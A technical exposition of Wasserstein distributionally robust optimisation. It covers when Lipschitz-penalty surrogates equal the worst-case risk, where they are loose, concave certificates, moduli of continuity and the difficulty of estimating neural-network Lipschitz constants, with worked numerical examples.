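The starting point $z_0$ makes no difference, because dividing by a large $t$ removes its effect. Researchers already knew that conditions of this type are sufficient. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) states one, and *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (Chu, Lin and Toh, 2024) lists a 2022 version by Gao and colleagues.

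*When Wasserstein DRO Reduces Exactly* (Huang, Li and Mao, 2026) adds a converse. If the loss has a convex tail, meaning that it agrees with some convex function outside a bounded region, then the surrogate equals the worst-case risk for every sample and every radius only if the condition holds. To see why, suppose that far from the data the average slope stays below $L$ by some margin $\delta$ in every direction. A steeper stretch near the data can then add only a fixed amount $B$ to the loss, so the worst-case risk rises by at most $B + (L - \delta)r$, which is less than the surrogate's increase of $Lr$ once $r$ exceeds $B/\delta$.

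The argument rules out equality at large radii but not at small ones. One example is a loss that is zero up to $z = 1$, rises with slope 2 until $z = 2$, and then rises with slope 1. If the only training point is at $z = 1$, the worst-case risk at radius $r$ is $2r$ for $r \le 1$, which equals the surrogate. For $r > 1$, the risk is $r + 1$, while the surrogate is still $2r$.

Huang and colleagues prove their order-1 result for a family of risk measures that includes the expected loss and the mean of the worst 5% of losses. For the mean of the worst 5%, the penalty is $20\,r\,\mathrm{Lip}(\theta)$, because the opponent can concentrate all the movement in that 5% of the mass. A modeller who cares about the tail of the losses can therefore still use the Lipschitz surrogate, but with a much heavier weight on the Lipschitz constant.

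Above order 1 the condition is much stricter. Let $t$ be the distance that a unit of mass moves. The rise in expected loss satisfies

$$\text{rise} \le L\,\mathbb{E}[t] \le L\,\big(\mathbb{E}[t^p]\big)^{1/p} \le L r.$$

For the rise to equal $Lr$, every step must be an equality. The middle one is an equality only if all the mass moves the same distance, so every training point has to move by exactly $r$. The first then requires each of these moves to raise the loss at the full rate. A sample may consist of copies of a single point, which can be anywhere, and the radius can be any size. Equality in every case therefore requires

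$$\sup_{\|u\| \le s} \ell(z + u) - \ell(z) = L s \quad \text{for every point } z \text{ and every distance } s > 0.$$

Huang and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient at every order above 1. It is sufficient because moving each training point by $r$ in the direction that most increases its loss raises every loss by $Lr$. No point moves more than $r$, so the adversarial risk also equals the surrogate for these losses.

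Among convex losses, only one family meets the condition:

$$\ell(z) = \max_i\,\{\beta_i^\top z + b_i\}, \qquad \|\beta_i\|_* = L \text{ for every } i.$$

The maximum may run over infinitely many pieces. From any point there must be a direction in which the loss rises at rate $L$, so a tangent plane at that point must have a gradient with dual norm $L$. A convex function is the maximum of its tangent planes, which leads to this form. Any flat or gentler region rules a loss out. For a linear model with fixed labels, the common losses compare as follows:

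| Loss | Equality at order 1 | Equality above order 1 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | yes | yes | slopes of equal size on both sides of zero |
| Hinge | yes | no | flat for points well on the correct side |
| Logistic | yes | no | steepest slope only in the limit |
| Huber | yes | no | gentle slope near zero error |
| Quantile, $\tau \ne 1/2$ | yes | no | different slopes on the two sides |

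The difference between orders can be large. Suppose a support vector machine has $\|\theta\|_* = 1$, the radius is 0.5, and the only training point has label 1 and score 3. The hinge loss stays at zero until the point has moved a distance of 2 towards the decision boundary. The surrogate is 0.5, which is also the worst-case risk at order 1. At order 2, the opponent does best by moving 1/64 of the mass a distance of 4, which raises the expected loss to only 1/32. Training a support vector machine with a norm penalty therefore minimises the exact worst-case risk at order 1, but possibly a very loose bound at order 2.

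Whether a loss qualifies can also depend on the choice of distance. The function $\max(3x_1 + 4x_2,\ 4x_1)$ has pieces with gradients $(3, 4)$ and $(4, 0)$. Their Euclidean norms are 5 and 4, so the loss does not qualify under Euclidean distance. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates, the dual norm is the largest absolute gradient entry, which is 4 for both pieces, so the loss qualifies.

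### Squared loss at order 2

For squared error the surrogate is infinite, but at order 2 the worst-case risk of a linear model with fixed labels has an exact formula:

$$R_r(\theta) = \Big(\sqrt{\hat R(\theta)} + r\|\theta\|_*\Big)^2.$$

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy established this result in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference* (2019). It follows in a few steps from the expression of Stefansson and colleagues in the first section. Let $e_i$ be the prediction error at training point $i$ and $t_i$ the distance that the opponent moves it. The worst case adds $t_i\|\theta\|_*$ to the size of each error, and order 2 requires the root mean square of the $t_i$ to be at most $r$. By the triangle inequality for root mean squares,

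$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_i (|e_i| + t_i\|\theta\|_*)^2\Big)^{1/2} \le \Big(\frac1n\sum_i e_i^2\Big)^{1/2} + \|\theta\|_*\Big(\frac1n\sum_i t_i^2\Big)^{1/2} \le \sqrt{\hat R(\theta)} + r\|\theta\|_*.$$

Both steps are equalities if the opponent uses the whole budget and makes each $t_i$ proportional to $|e_i|$. If the errors are all zero, any way of using the full budget gives equality.

The square root appears because the squared loss is the square of the absolute error, which, unlike the squared loss, has a finite Lipschitz constant. The root of the average loss is the root mean square of the absolute errors, and order 2 averages distances in the same way. The formula reproduces both order-2 results from the earlier sections: $(\sqrt2 + 1)^2 \approx 5.83$ for the errors of 0 and 2, and $(\sqrt{2/3} + 0.5)^2 \approx 1.73$ for the loss $(z - 1)^2$ on the points 0, 1 and 2. In the second case, the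 opponent moves the two outer points by about 0.61 each and leaves the middle one in place because its error is zero.

Multiplying out the square gives

$$R_r(\theta) = \hat R(\theta) + 2r\|\theta\|_*\sqrt{\hat R(\theta)} + r^2\|\theta\|_*^2.$$

So the weight on the norm depends on how well the model fits. For the same parameters, the penalty is larger when the model's errors are large, because the squared loss is steeper there. Squaring does not change which model has the lowest value, so training can minimise $\sqrt{\hat R(\theta)} + r\|\theta\|_*$ instead. If the size of a move is the largest change in any one feature, this is the square-root lasso, which statisticians had already introduced for another reason. Chu and colleagues explain that the best penalty weight for the ordinary lasso depends on the noise level in the data, while the square-root version can use a weight that does not.

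Chu and colleagues write the order-1 and order-2 results as a single formula. Suppose the loss is the $p$-th power of a function $\psi$, which must be non-negative if $p$ is above 1. Under conditions that they specify, the worst-case risk at order $p$ is

$$\Big(\big(\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i \psi(z_i)^p\big)^{1/p} + r\,\mathrm{Lip}(\psi)\Big)^p.$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives the Lipschitz surrogate, and $p = 2$ with the absolute error for $\psi$ gives the square-root form.

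The bound also equals the worst case for powers of the hinge loss, although it does not for the hinge loss itself above order 1. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) shows that, for a loss of the form $\max(0, z - m)$, the opponent reaches the worst case by shifting each point in proportion to its current loss, so points with zero loss do not move. Huang and colleagues show that, for convex $\psi$, the root formula holds for every sample and radius exactly when $\psi$ is the maximum of zero and a set of linear pieces whose gradients all have the same dual norm. The flat region does not break the equality because the opponent can put the budget into points that already have a positive loss, and the power makes it worthwhile to do so.

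### Worst cases that depend on distant points

The proof at order 1 moves a share of the mass that shrinks to zero further and further away. For some losses, this is the only way to approach the surrogate. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example with a single training point at 0 and loss $\max(0, z - 1)$. With radius 1, moving half the mass to 2 gives an expected loss of 0.5, moving a tenth to 10 gives 0.9, and moving a hundredth to 100 gives 0.99. The supremum is 1, but no distribution reaches it. The loss is smaller than the distance from 0 everywhere except at 0, so moving any mass gives an expected loss below the average distance moved, which is at most 1.

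Logistic regression behaves the same way. For one training point with label 1, a score of 2, $\|\theta\|_* = 1$ and $r = 0.5$, the loss at that point is 0.127 and the surrogate is 0.627.

| Share of the mass that moves | Distance | Score after the move | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.201 |
| 10% | 5 | −3 | 0.419 |
| 1% | 50 | −48 | 0.606 |
| 0.1% | 500 | −498 | 0.625 |

To come within 0.01 of the surrogate, the opponent needs data points hundreds of times further away than the radius. Arguably, no real camera or hospital produces such data, so the penalty may guard against events that will not happen. Minimising the surrogate still minimises the worst-case risk, because the two are equal, but the worst-case risk at order 1 may not be the right thing to minimise.

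Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give conditions under which distant points are unnecessary. For regression they require minimal dispersion, which means that at least one training point must lie where the outer loss is steepest, whatever the weights. In support vector regression, for example, some prediction error must always exceed the tolerance. For classification they require non-separability, which for the hinge loss means that no linear model brings the loss to zero on every training point. If the relevant condition holds, the opponent can reach the surrogate by moving training points without splitting their mass. Once a convex loss reaches its steepest slope, it keeps that slope as its argument moves further in the same direction. Moving one such point by $nr$ therefore raises the average loss by the full $r\,\mathrm{Lip}(\theta)$.

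In a sample of 10,000 points, $nr$ is still an enormous distance. But the opponent can split the budget among all the points on the steepest part of the loss. If these make up a fraction $s$ of the sample, each has to move only $r/s$. For a support vector machine with a fifth of its training points on the steep part, each of those points has to move only $5r$. With the absolute loss, the loss at every point can rise at full slope, so no point has to move further than $r$. The objection therefore matters little for regression with absolute errors, and much more for a classifier that fits nearly all its training points well.

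The logistic loss never satisfies the condition, because its slope approaches the maximum only as the score goes to infinity. Quantile regression fails it too unless $\tau = 1/2$, since some choice of weights puts all the data on the side where the loss has the smaller slope. A support vector machine fails it whenever the classes are linearly separable. In large samples, the difference between the bound and the worst case may still be tiny. Suppose $\|\theta\|_* = 1$ and every training point has zero hinge loss, and let $d$ be the shortest distance that any of them must move before its loss starts to rise. If $nr > d$, shifting that point by $nr$ raises the average loss by $r - d/n$. With $d = 2$ and 1,000 points, this is only 0.002 less than $r$. But the point has to move $1000r$, so the small difference does not answer the sceptic.

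Making the opponent move each data point whole is one way to rule out moving vanishing shares of mass, but it makes the problem harder to solve. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues know of no efficient general method for computing that worst case when their conditions fail. The worst case over the Wasserstein ball is tractable for the same convex losses with any sample, which they see as a reason to prefer it.

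A higher order limits distant moves directly. At order 2, a share $q$ of the mass can move at most $r/\sqrt q$, so it can add at most $\sqrt q\,L r$ to the expected loss. One per cent of the mass can contribute no more than a tenth of the penalty, while at order 1 it can contribute nearly all of it. However, the bound equals the worst case for far fewer losses at order 2. For most of the losses in the table above, the bound is exact at order 1 only because the opponent can move a little mass very far.

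The modeller can also forbid impossible data, for example by limiting pixel values to their true range. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that a worst distribution then exists if the permitted region is convex, closed and bounded, and the loss is a maximum of finitely many concave functions. But their equality for convex losses becomes only an upper bound. In their example with a training point at 0, suppose no value can exceed 3. With radius 1, the opponent does best by moving a third of the mass to 3, where the loss is 2. The worst-case risk falls to 2/3, while the surrogate remains at 1.

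## Where the bound is loose, and by how much

The equality theorem for convex losses requires that the order is 1, the data can take any value, and the loss is convex (Kuhn et al., 2019 tutorial). With most neural networks the loss is not convex, image data are limited to a range of pixel values, and many modellers prefer a higher order. Any of these can leave a gap between the surrogate and the worst-case risk. Errors in estimating the Lipschitz constant are a separate problem, so we assume for now that we know its true value.

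Suppose all the training points are at 0 and the loss depends only on the distance from 0. The loss is zero up to distance 1, rises with slope 10 until it reaches 1 at distance 1.1, and stays at 1 after that. This is a crude picture of a confident classifier, where the loss could be one minus the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, and the rise would be the decision boundary.

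At order 1, the opponent does best by moving a share $r/1.1$ of the mass to distance 1.1. The worst-case risk is therefore $r/1.1$ until $r$ reaches 1.1, and 1 after that. The sample average is 0 and the Lipschitz constant is 10, so the surrogate is $10r$, which is 11 times the worst-case risk for $r$ up to 1.1.

| Radius | Worst-case risk, order 1 | Worst-case risk, order 2 | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
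| 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.00008 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.008 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.207 | 5 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

At radius 0.1 the surrogate reaches 1, the highest value the loss can take, while the true value at order 1 is about 0.09. At larger radii the surrogate exceeds 1, so it is looser than the trivial bound of 1.

### Distant cliffs and ceilings

The factor of 11 depends only on where the steep stretch of the loss starts and how wide it is. If it starts at distance $a$ from the data and has width $b$, with a flat loss on both sides, the opponent gains at most $b/(a+b)$ times the Lipschitz constant per unit of distance, so the penalty in the surrogate is $1 + a/b$ times too high. Sharper decision boundaries make the bound looser. If the loss climbed from 0 to 1 between distances 1 and 1.01, the worst-case risk would rise by only 9%, to $r/1.01$, but the surrogate would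 rise tenfold, to $100r$.

The slack arises because the loss stops rising before it has made up for the flat region that the mass has to cross first. At order 1, distance from the data does not cause slack by itself. If the loss kept rising with slope 10 beyond distance 1.1, the worst-case risk would equal the surrogate, as it does for any loss that keeps its steepest slope far from the data.

A ceiling can also cause slack when the steep stretch starts right at the data. Chu and colleagues work this out for the hard sigmoid, a loss that is 0 for scores below $-1$, rises with slope 1/2, and stays at 1 for scores above 1. Take a linear score with $\|\theta\|_* = 1$. If every data point has a score of 0, the sample average is 1/2 and the surrogate is exact up to radius 1. At that radius all the mass has reached the ceiling, so beyond it the worst-case risk stays at 1 while the surrogate keeps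 growing. On another sample, where the same model gives every point a score of $-3$, the data must move a distance of 4 to reach the ceiling, so the worst-case risk is $r/4$ up to radius 4. The surrogate is $r/2$, twice as high.

The expected loss can't exceed the ceiling, so we can cap the surrogate there. In the worked example, this removes the impossible values above 1 but leaves the bound 11 times too high for every radius up to 0.1.

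Chu and colleagues get a tighter bound by measuring slopes only from the training points:

$$L_{\text{data}} = \max_i\ \sup_{z \ne z_i} \frac{|\ell(\theta; z) - \ell(\theta; z_i)|}{\|z - z_i\|}.$$

Every unit of mass starts at a training point, so the transport argument still works with this constant in place of $\mathrm{Lip}(\theta)$. In the worked example the constant is $1/1.1$, which makes the bound exact up to radius 1.1. More generally, Chu and colleagues prove equality at order 1 if each training point has a destination at least $r$ away to which the loss rises at very nearly this rate. The destination must be that far away because all the mass could reach a closer one with budget left over. Finding this constant once again requires a search over destinations, and Chu and colleagues leave an efficient method to future research.

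### Limits on the data

Suppose the loss is $|z|$, the data are confined to the interval from $-1$ to 1, and half the training points lie at each end. Every training point already has the highest possible loss, 1, so the worst-case risk is 1 at every radius $r$. The surrogate is $1 + r$, which exceeds the worst-case risk by the full penalty $r$, even though the loss is convex.

With the training points at $-c$ and $c$ instead, the worst-case risk is $c + r$ until it reaches 1, so the surrogate is exact up to radius $1 - c$. The boundary matters here only if the data lie closer to it than the radius. This happens in images, where many pixels are fully black or white. Suppose the loss on a two-pixel image is $3x_1 + 4x_2$, and $x_2$ is already at its upper limit in the only training image. Under Euclidean distance, the opponent can raise the loss only by changing $x_1$, at a rate of 3, while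 the surrogate uses the full slope of 5.

Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, point out that the Lipschitz constant need only hold on the permitted region. If the data in the worked example could never go beyond distance 1, the loss would be zero on the whole region, so the restricted constant would be 0 and the surrogate would be exact. Restricting the constant does not help with $|z|$, whose slope is already 1 inside the interval.

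The steepest part of the loss can also lie at the edge of the region. Chu and colleagues give an example with the loss $t \log t + (1-t)\log(1-t)$, where $t = \theta z$ and $\theta$ and $z$ lie between 0 and 1. Its slope grows without limit as $z$ approaches 0, so the surrogate is infinite. But for $\theta = 0.8$ and one training point at $z = 0.5$, the average slope from the point to the edge at $z = 0$ is only 1.35. The worst-case risk is the sample average plus $1.35r$ for radii below 0.5, and 0 for larger radii.

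### Orders above 1

A higher order penalises distant moves more heavily, which in the worked example lowers the worst-case risk from $r/1.1$ at order 1 to $(r/1.1)^2$ at order 2. At order 2, the surrogate is 121 times too high at radius 0.1 and 1,210 times too high at radius 0.01, so the relative error grows as the radius shrinks.

For small radii, what matters at higher orders is the slope at the training points. If the loss is smooth and does not grow too fast,

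$$R_r(\theta) \approx \hat R(\theta) + r \Big( \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|\nabla \ell(\theta; z_i)\|_*^q \Big)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The expression after $r$ is a kind of average slope, taken as the root mean square at order 2 and the plain mean at order $\infty$. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) proves the lower bound by letting each training point move to a single new place, which shows that the increase in loss is at least $r$ times the average slope, minus a correction that shrinks faster than $r$. For small radii, the slack is therefore roughly $r$ times the difference between the Lipschitz constant and this average.

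For example, a logistic regression with $\|\theta\|_* = 1$ might have ten training points, nine with a score of 3 in favour of their label and one on the decision boundary. The slope of the loss is 0.047 at each of the nine and 0.5 at the tenth.

| Order | Increase in worst-case risk per unit of radius | Factor by which the penalty is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (small radius) | 0.164 | 6 |
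| $\infty$ (small radius) | 0.093 | 11 |

As the classifier fits its training data better, the loss becomes flatter at most of the training points, and the factor by which the bound is loose grows at orders above 1.

*Nash Equilibria, Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) extends the earlier order-2 bound for smooth losses to higher whole-number orders. The extended bound has penalties on successive derivatives at the data and a final Lipschitz term for the remainder. A corollary replaces the penalties at the data with Lipschitz constants, which makes the formula simpler but the bound looser.

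The small-radius formula is an approximation and can underestimate the worst-case risk. In the worked example, the slope at the data is zero, so the formula gives zero at every radius and misses the cliff. Training with a gradient penalty has the same weakness.

### A guarantee from the convex envelope

If a loss is nearly convex, we might expect the surrogate to be nearly exact at order 1. Cranko and colleagues make this precise with the convex envelope, the highest convex function that is nowhere above the loss. For a loss of one variable, picture a string pulled tight against the underside of the graph. It follows the graph where the loss is convex and passes straight beneath any bumps. Write $\check\ell$ for the envelope, and let $[x]_+$ stand for $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Their theorem is

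$$\text{slack} \le r\,\mathrm{Lip}(\ell) - \Big[\, r\,\mathrm{Lip}(\check\ell) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\ell(z_i) - \check\ell(z_i)\big) \Big]_+ .$$

The loss is at least as high as its envelope everywhere, so its worst-case risk is at least the envelope's. Because the envelope is convex, its worst-case risk is exactly its average over the training points plus $r\,\mathrm{Lip}(\check\ell)$, and this is a lower bound on the worst-case risk of the original loss. The loss's average over the training points is another lower bound, since the opponent can leave the data unchanged. Subtracting the higher of the two bounds from the surrogate gives the theorem. If the loss is convex, it equals its envelope and the slack is zero.

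The theorem gives the exact slack for a variant of the worked example in which the loss keeps rising with slope 1 after the cliff. The envelope is then $\max(0, |z| - 1)$, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and agrees with the loss at the data, so the theorem limits the slack to $10r - r = 9r$. The worst-case risk is $r$, which the opponent approaches by moving a little mass very far, so the slack is exactly $9r$.

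In the original example, where the loss is flat after the cliff, the theorem gives no useful guarantee. A convex function on an unbounded space is either constant or rises without limit in some direction. The envelope of a loss with a ceiling cannot rise without limit, so it is constant and its Lipschitz constant is 0. The bracket then vanishes, and the theorem shows only that the slack is at most $10r$, the whole penalty. This already follows from the fact that the worst-case risk is never below the sample average. The same happens with any bounded loss when the data can take any value, including the probability of error and the zero-one loss.

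Cranko and colleagues also prove that, if the loss reaches a maximum, no smaller bound on the slack holds for every data distribution. Their proof puts all the data at that maximum, where moving the data can't raise the loss, so the entire penalty is slack. A smaller bound would have to depend on where the data lie, but a typical sample may have much less slack than this worst case.

The theorem does not carry over to data confined to a bounded region, because its proof lets the opponent move mass anywhere in the space. Take the loss $|z|$ on the interval from $-1$ to $1$. The formula would give zero slack because the loss is convex there, but the true slack is $r$ when the data sit at the two endpoints.

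The bound looks tighter in simulation. Cranko and colleagues generated 100 random classifiers, each a weighted sum of 100 Gaussian bumps centred on images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They drew the weights uniformly between $-2$ and 2 and set the width of the bumps to the median distance between images. For each classifier they plotted the surrogate against the adversarial risk, which they estimated with a gradient-based attack on the images. The points lay close to the diagonal, and since the worst-case risk lies between the two, the slack must also have been small. The attack may have missed the worst perturbations, but then the true gap would be even smaller than the plotted one.

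The convex-envelope theorem can't explain this result, because a finite sum of Gaussian bumps is bounded. The choice of width is a more likely explanation. A Gaussian bump is steepest one width from its centre, and the width was set to the median distance, so a typical other image lies about that far away. These classifiers therefore tend to be steep close to the data, and their slope changes slowly as an image moves. Their weights were also random. A trained network can be flat around its training images and steep at a boundary some distance away, as in the worked example, but the simulation did not test that case.

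### Concave certificates

The surrogate uses the same slope for moves of every length. Chu replaces it with a curve. For each distance $t$, let

$$\Delta(t) = \max_i\ \sup_{\|z - z_i\| \le t} \big[\ell(\theta; z) - \ell(\theta; z_i)\big]$$

be the largest rise in loss within distance $t$ of any training point. Let $C$ be the least concave curve that lies on or above $\Delta$. At order 1, Chu's concave certificate is

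$$R_r(\theta) \le \hat R(\theta) + C(r).$$

The proof again traces the mass back to its origin. A move of length $d$ raises the loss by at most $\Delta(d)$, which is at most $C(d)$. Because $C$ is concave, the average of $C(d)$ over all moves is at most $C$ at the average distance, and that distance is at most $r$. The loss need not be convex or differentiable, and its Lipschitz constant may be infinite. If the constant is finite, the line $\mathrm{Lip}(\theta)\,t$ is concave and lies above $\Delta$, so the certificate is never higher than the surrogate.

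In the worked example, $\Delta$ is zero up to distance 1, rises to 1 at distance 1.1 and then stays flat. The least concave curve above it rises in a straight line from the origin to height 1 at distance 1.1, then stays flat. Its height at $r$ is $r/1.1$ up to radius 1.1 and 1 after that, which is exactly the worst-case risk. The certificate is exact at order 1 whenever all the data are at one point. This is because the opponent can split the mass between two distances, so every point on a straight piece of the concave curve corresponds to a distribution the opponent can choose or at least approach.

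At order $p$, the method plots the largest rise against $t^p$ instead of $t$, draws the smallest concave curve that lies on or above the plot, and evaluates it at $r^p$. In the worked example at order 2, the top of the cliff is at $1.1^2 = 1.21$ on this axis, and the certificate is $r^2/1.21$, which is again exact. Chu proves that the certificate never rises as the order increases, so it falls with the worst-case risk, while the surrogate does not change.

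With data at several places, the certificate can still be far too high because $\Delta$ takes the largest rise over all the training points. Suppose 99 of 100 training points are at 0 and the last is at 1, the foot of the cliff. From there the loss rises by 1 within a distance of 0.1, so the certificate at radius 0.1 is 1, the same as the surrogate. But that point carries only 1% of the mass, so moving it to the top adds only 0.01 to the expected loss and uses 0.001 of the budget. The remaining 0.099 is enough to move 9% of the mass from 0 to the top. The worst-case risk is therefore 0.1, a tenth of the certificate. The constant $L_{\text{data}}$ has the same weakness, since this one point raises it from $1/1.1$ to 10.

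Chu also gives a lower bound, which treats each training point separately with a budget of $r$. In this example it is 0.1, equal to the true value. The two bounds together show only that the worst-case risk is between 0.1 and 1. We could find the exact value by drawing a separate curve for each training point and searching for the best division of the budget among them, but this is the opponent's original problem in another form.

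### Curves for neural networks

Finding the largest rise in loss around each training point is often intractable for a deep network. Chu therefore relaxes the certificate to an adversarial score, which is any non-decreasing concave curve that bounds the rise in loss from every starting point, not only from the data. Such curves can be composed layer by layer. If one layer's output changes by at most $F_1(t)$ when its input moves by $t$, and the next layer's by at most $F_2(t)$, then moving the first layer's input by $t$ changes the second layer's output by at most $F_2(F_1(t))$.

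The gain comes from layers whose output is bounded. The function tanh, which many networks apply to each unit, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but moving its input by $t$ changes its output by at most $2\tanh(t/2)$. This limit is 1.52 for a move of 2 and never exceeds 2. Layer normalisation, common in language models, includes a step that divides a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers by $\sqrt{\|x\|^2/n + c}$, where the small constant $c$ prevents division by zero. This step has a Lipschitz constant of $1/\sqrt c$, or 316 for $c = 0.00001$. Chu's curve for it is $t/\sqrt{t^2/(4n) + c}$. With 100 units and a move of length 1, the curve limits the change to about 20, while the Lipschitz bound is 316.

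The method also gives a finite bound for some losses whose surrogate is infinite. One example is the square root of the absolute error, which has unlimited slope near zero error. For a linear model with fixed labels, the worst-case risk under this loss exceeds the sample average by at most $\sqrt{r\|\theta\|_*}$, which is 0.1 when $\|\theta\|_* = 1$ and $r = 0.01$.

Chu tested the adversarial score on a regression problem built from Madrid's road network. The task was to predict the shortest travel time to the city centre from a junction's two map coordinates, using 1,000 random junctions as data. The model was a neural network with two layers of 16 tanh units, trained on absolute error. Chu compared the score with the Lipschitz penalty and the small-radius slope formula for radii up to 0.001. The score stayed well below the Lipschitz penalty at the largest radius throughout training, and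 it varied less than the slope formula. All three rose as the training loss fell, so a better fit came with greater sensitivity to the data.

The radius allowed large changes to the labels, because moving a label by one unit counted as a distance of only 0.0001. At radius 0.001, the opponent could move every label by 10 units and add 10 to the average loss, so no valid certificate at that radius could be lower than 10. The score is a tighter bound than the Lipschitz penalty on this network, but the comparison does not measure how far either is above the worst-case risk. The network has only two input coordinates, so a fine grid search could have given a good estimate of that risk.

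The score covers every possible starting point, so it loses part of what the concave certificate gained. In the worked example, a point at the foot of the cliff is a possible starting point even though no data lie there. The lowest possible score is therefore $\min(10r, 1)$, the same as the capped surrogate. This relaxation removes the slack due to the ceiling, but not that due to the distance between the data and the cliff.

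### Moduli of continuity

The curve behind the adversarial score is closely related to an older object, the modulus of continuity. For a loss, it is

$$\omega(t) = \sup_{\|z - z'\| \le t} |\ell(\theta; z) - \ell(\theta; z')|,$$

the largest difference in loss between any two points at most $t$ apart. Dölz, Multerer and Palma (2026), in *Beyond Lipschitz*, propose it as a replacement for the Lipschitz constant as a measure of how robust a network is. The constant is the slope of the lowest straight line through the origin that stays on or above $\omega$, so it keeps one number from the whole curve. Their example is tanh on the interval from $-100$ to 100. The Lipschitz constant of 1 allows a difference of 200 between the two ends, but the actual difference is 2.

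To bound the worst-case risk at order 1, we need the least concave curve above $\omega$, for the same reason as in Chu's proof. If the permitted region is convex, this curve is at most twice $\omega$. A move of length $s$ divides into at most $1 + s/t$ steps of length $t$ or less, so $\omega(s) \le (1 + s/t)\,\omega(t)$. The right-hand side is a straight line in $s$, so the least concave curve never rises above it and is at most $2\omega(t)$ at $s = t$.

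Dölz and colleagues estimate the modulus from data by comparing all pairs of samples, or pairs within random batches for large data sets, so they need no access to the inside of the network. On a data set of Californian house prices, the modulus curve of a well-fitted network followed that of the data at larger distances, while an overfitted network overshot it and an underfitted one hardly varied at any distance. The curve for the training set alone nearly matched the curve for the training and test data together, scoring 0.992 for the house prices and 1.00 for MNIST, where 1 is a perfect match.

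These results support using the estimate as a diagnostic for new data from the same source, but it is not an upper bound on the worst-case risk, because the largest difference among the samples cannot exceed the true one. Dölz and colleagues prove that the error is small if the samples cover the region densely, but sampling images that densely is infeasible. Even a grid with two values per pixel has about $10^{236}$ points for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. In the worked example, every sample is at 0, so the estimated curve is zero at every distance and does not show the cliff.

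## Estimating the Lipschitz constant of a neural network

The Lipschitz constant of a linear model is a dual norm, which is easy to compute. Computing the constant exactly for a neural network is usually infeasible, so the surrogate has to use an estimate. An estimate that is too high keeps the bound valid but makes the penalty too heavy, adding to any slack that remains with the exact constant. If the estimate is 20 times too high, the penalty is 20 times larger than it would be with the exact constant. An estimate that is too low is worse, because the sample average plus $r$ times the estimate may then be below the worst-case risk, so it is no longer a guaranteed upper bound.

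### Why exact computation is hard

Take a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs),

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} a_i \max(0,\ w_i^\top x + b_i).$$

At any input, the gradient is the sum of the vectors $a_i w_i$ over the units that are on. It is the same for all inputs that share an on-off pattern, so the Lipschitz constant is the largest dual norm of these gradients over all patterns that some input produces. With two inputs and 8 units, at most 37 of the 256 patterns can occur, because 8 lines cut a plane into at most 37 regions. With 784 inputs and 100 units, all $2^{100} \approx 10^{30}$ patterns can occur.

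Computing the Lipschitz constant of a neural network exactly is NP-hard, even for two layers of weights with ReLUs between them. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, credit this result to Virmaux and Scaman (2018). Jordan and Dimakis (2020) added that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a good approximation either, if the exponential time hypothesis holds. This hypothesis, which is widely believed, states that 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, takes exponential time. These results concern the hardest networks, and a particular network may be easier.

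The loss with a cliff from the previous section makes a good test case because it is itself a small ReLU network. To the right of the data, it equals

$$\max(0,\ 10(x - 1)) - \max(0,\ 10(x - 1.1)).$$

The first unit switches on at 1 and gives the function a slope of 10. The second switches on at 1.1 and cancels that slope. The three activation patterns that occur have slopes 0, 10 and 0, so the Lipschitz constant is 10.

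### Multiplying the layer norms

The upper bound that takes the least computation is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. For Euclidean distance, the constant of a layer's weights is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. In the test case, the first layer has norm $\sqrt{200}$ and the second $\sqrt2$, so the product is 20 and the inflation factor is 2.

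The product of the layers' spectral norms equals the network's Lipschitz constant only if the output direction that each layer stretches most is also the one that the next layer stretches most. Suppose a layer with weight matrix $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0.1)$ is followed by one with $\mathrm{diag}(0.1, 1)$. Both norms are 1, so their product is 1. But the first layer shrinks the second coordinate tenfold and the second layer shrinks the first, so together they multiply every vector by 0.1. The true constant is therefore 0.1, with or without ReLUs between the layers. Five such pairs in a row form a ten-layer network with a constant of 0.00001, while the product is still 1, so the inflation factor is 100,000.

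Virmaux and Scaman's refinement, SeqLip, checks how well neighbouring layers line up. For each junction between layers, it multiplies the product by

$$\sqrt{(1 - \rho - \rho')\,c^2 + \rho + \rho' + \rho\rho'}.$$

Here $c$ measures the overlap between the direction in which the first layer's output is largest and the direction the next layer stretches most, after the activation function has scaled each coordinate in the least favourable way. The ratios $\rho$ and $\rho'$ are the second-largest stretch divided by the largest in each of the two layers. In the ten-layer example, $c = 0$ and both ratios are 0.1, so each of the nine junctions between layers contributes a factor of 0.46. The bound falls from 1 to about 0.0009, which is still 89 times too high.

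For wide layers whose main directions are random and independent, $c$ is close to $1/\pi$. If each layer also stretches one direction far more than the rest, the layer product is too high by a factor of about $\pi^{L-1}$ for $L$ layers, which is 97 for five layers and nearly 3 billion for twenty. This factor is only a rule of thumb because, as Luo and colleagues point out, training makes the directions in neighbouring layers depend on each other. Dividing the layer product by it can therefore give an estimate that is too low.

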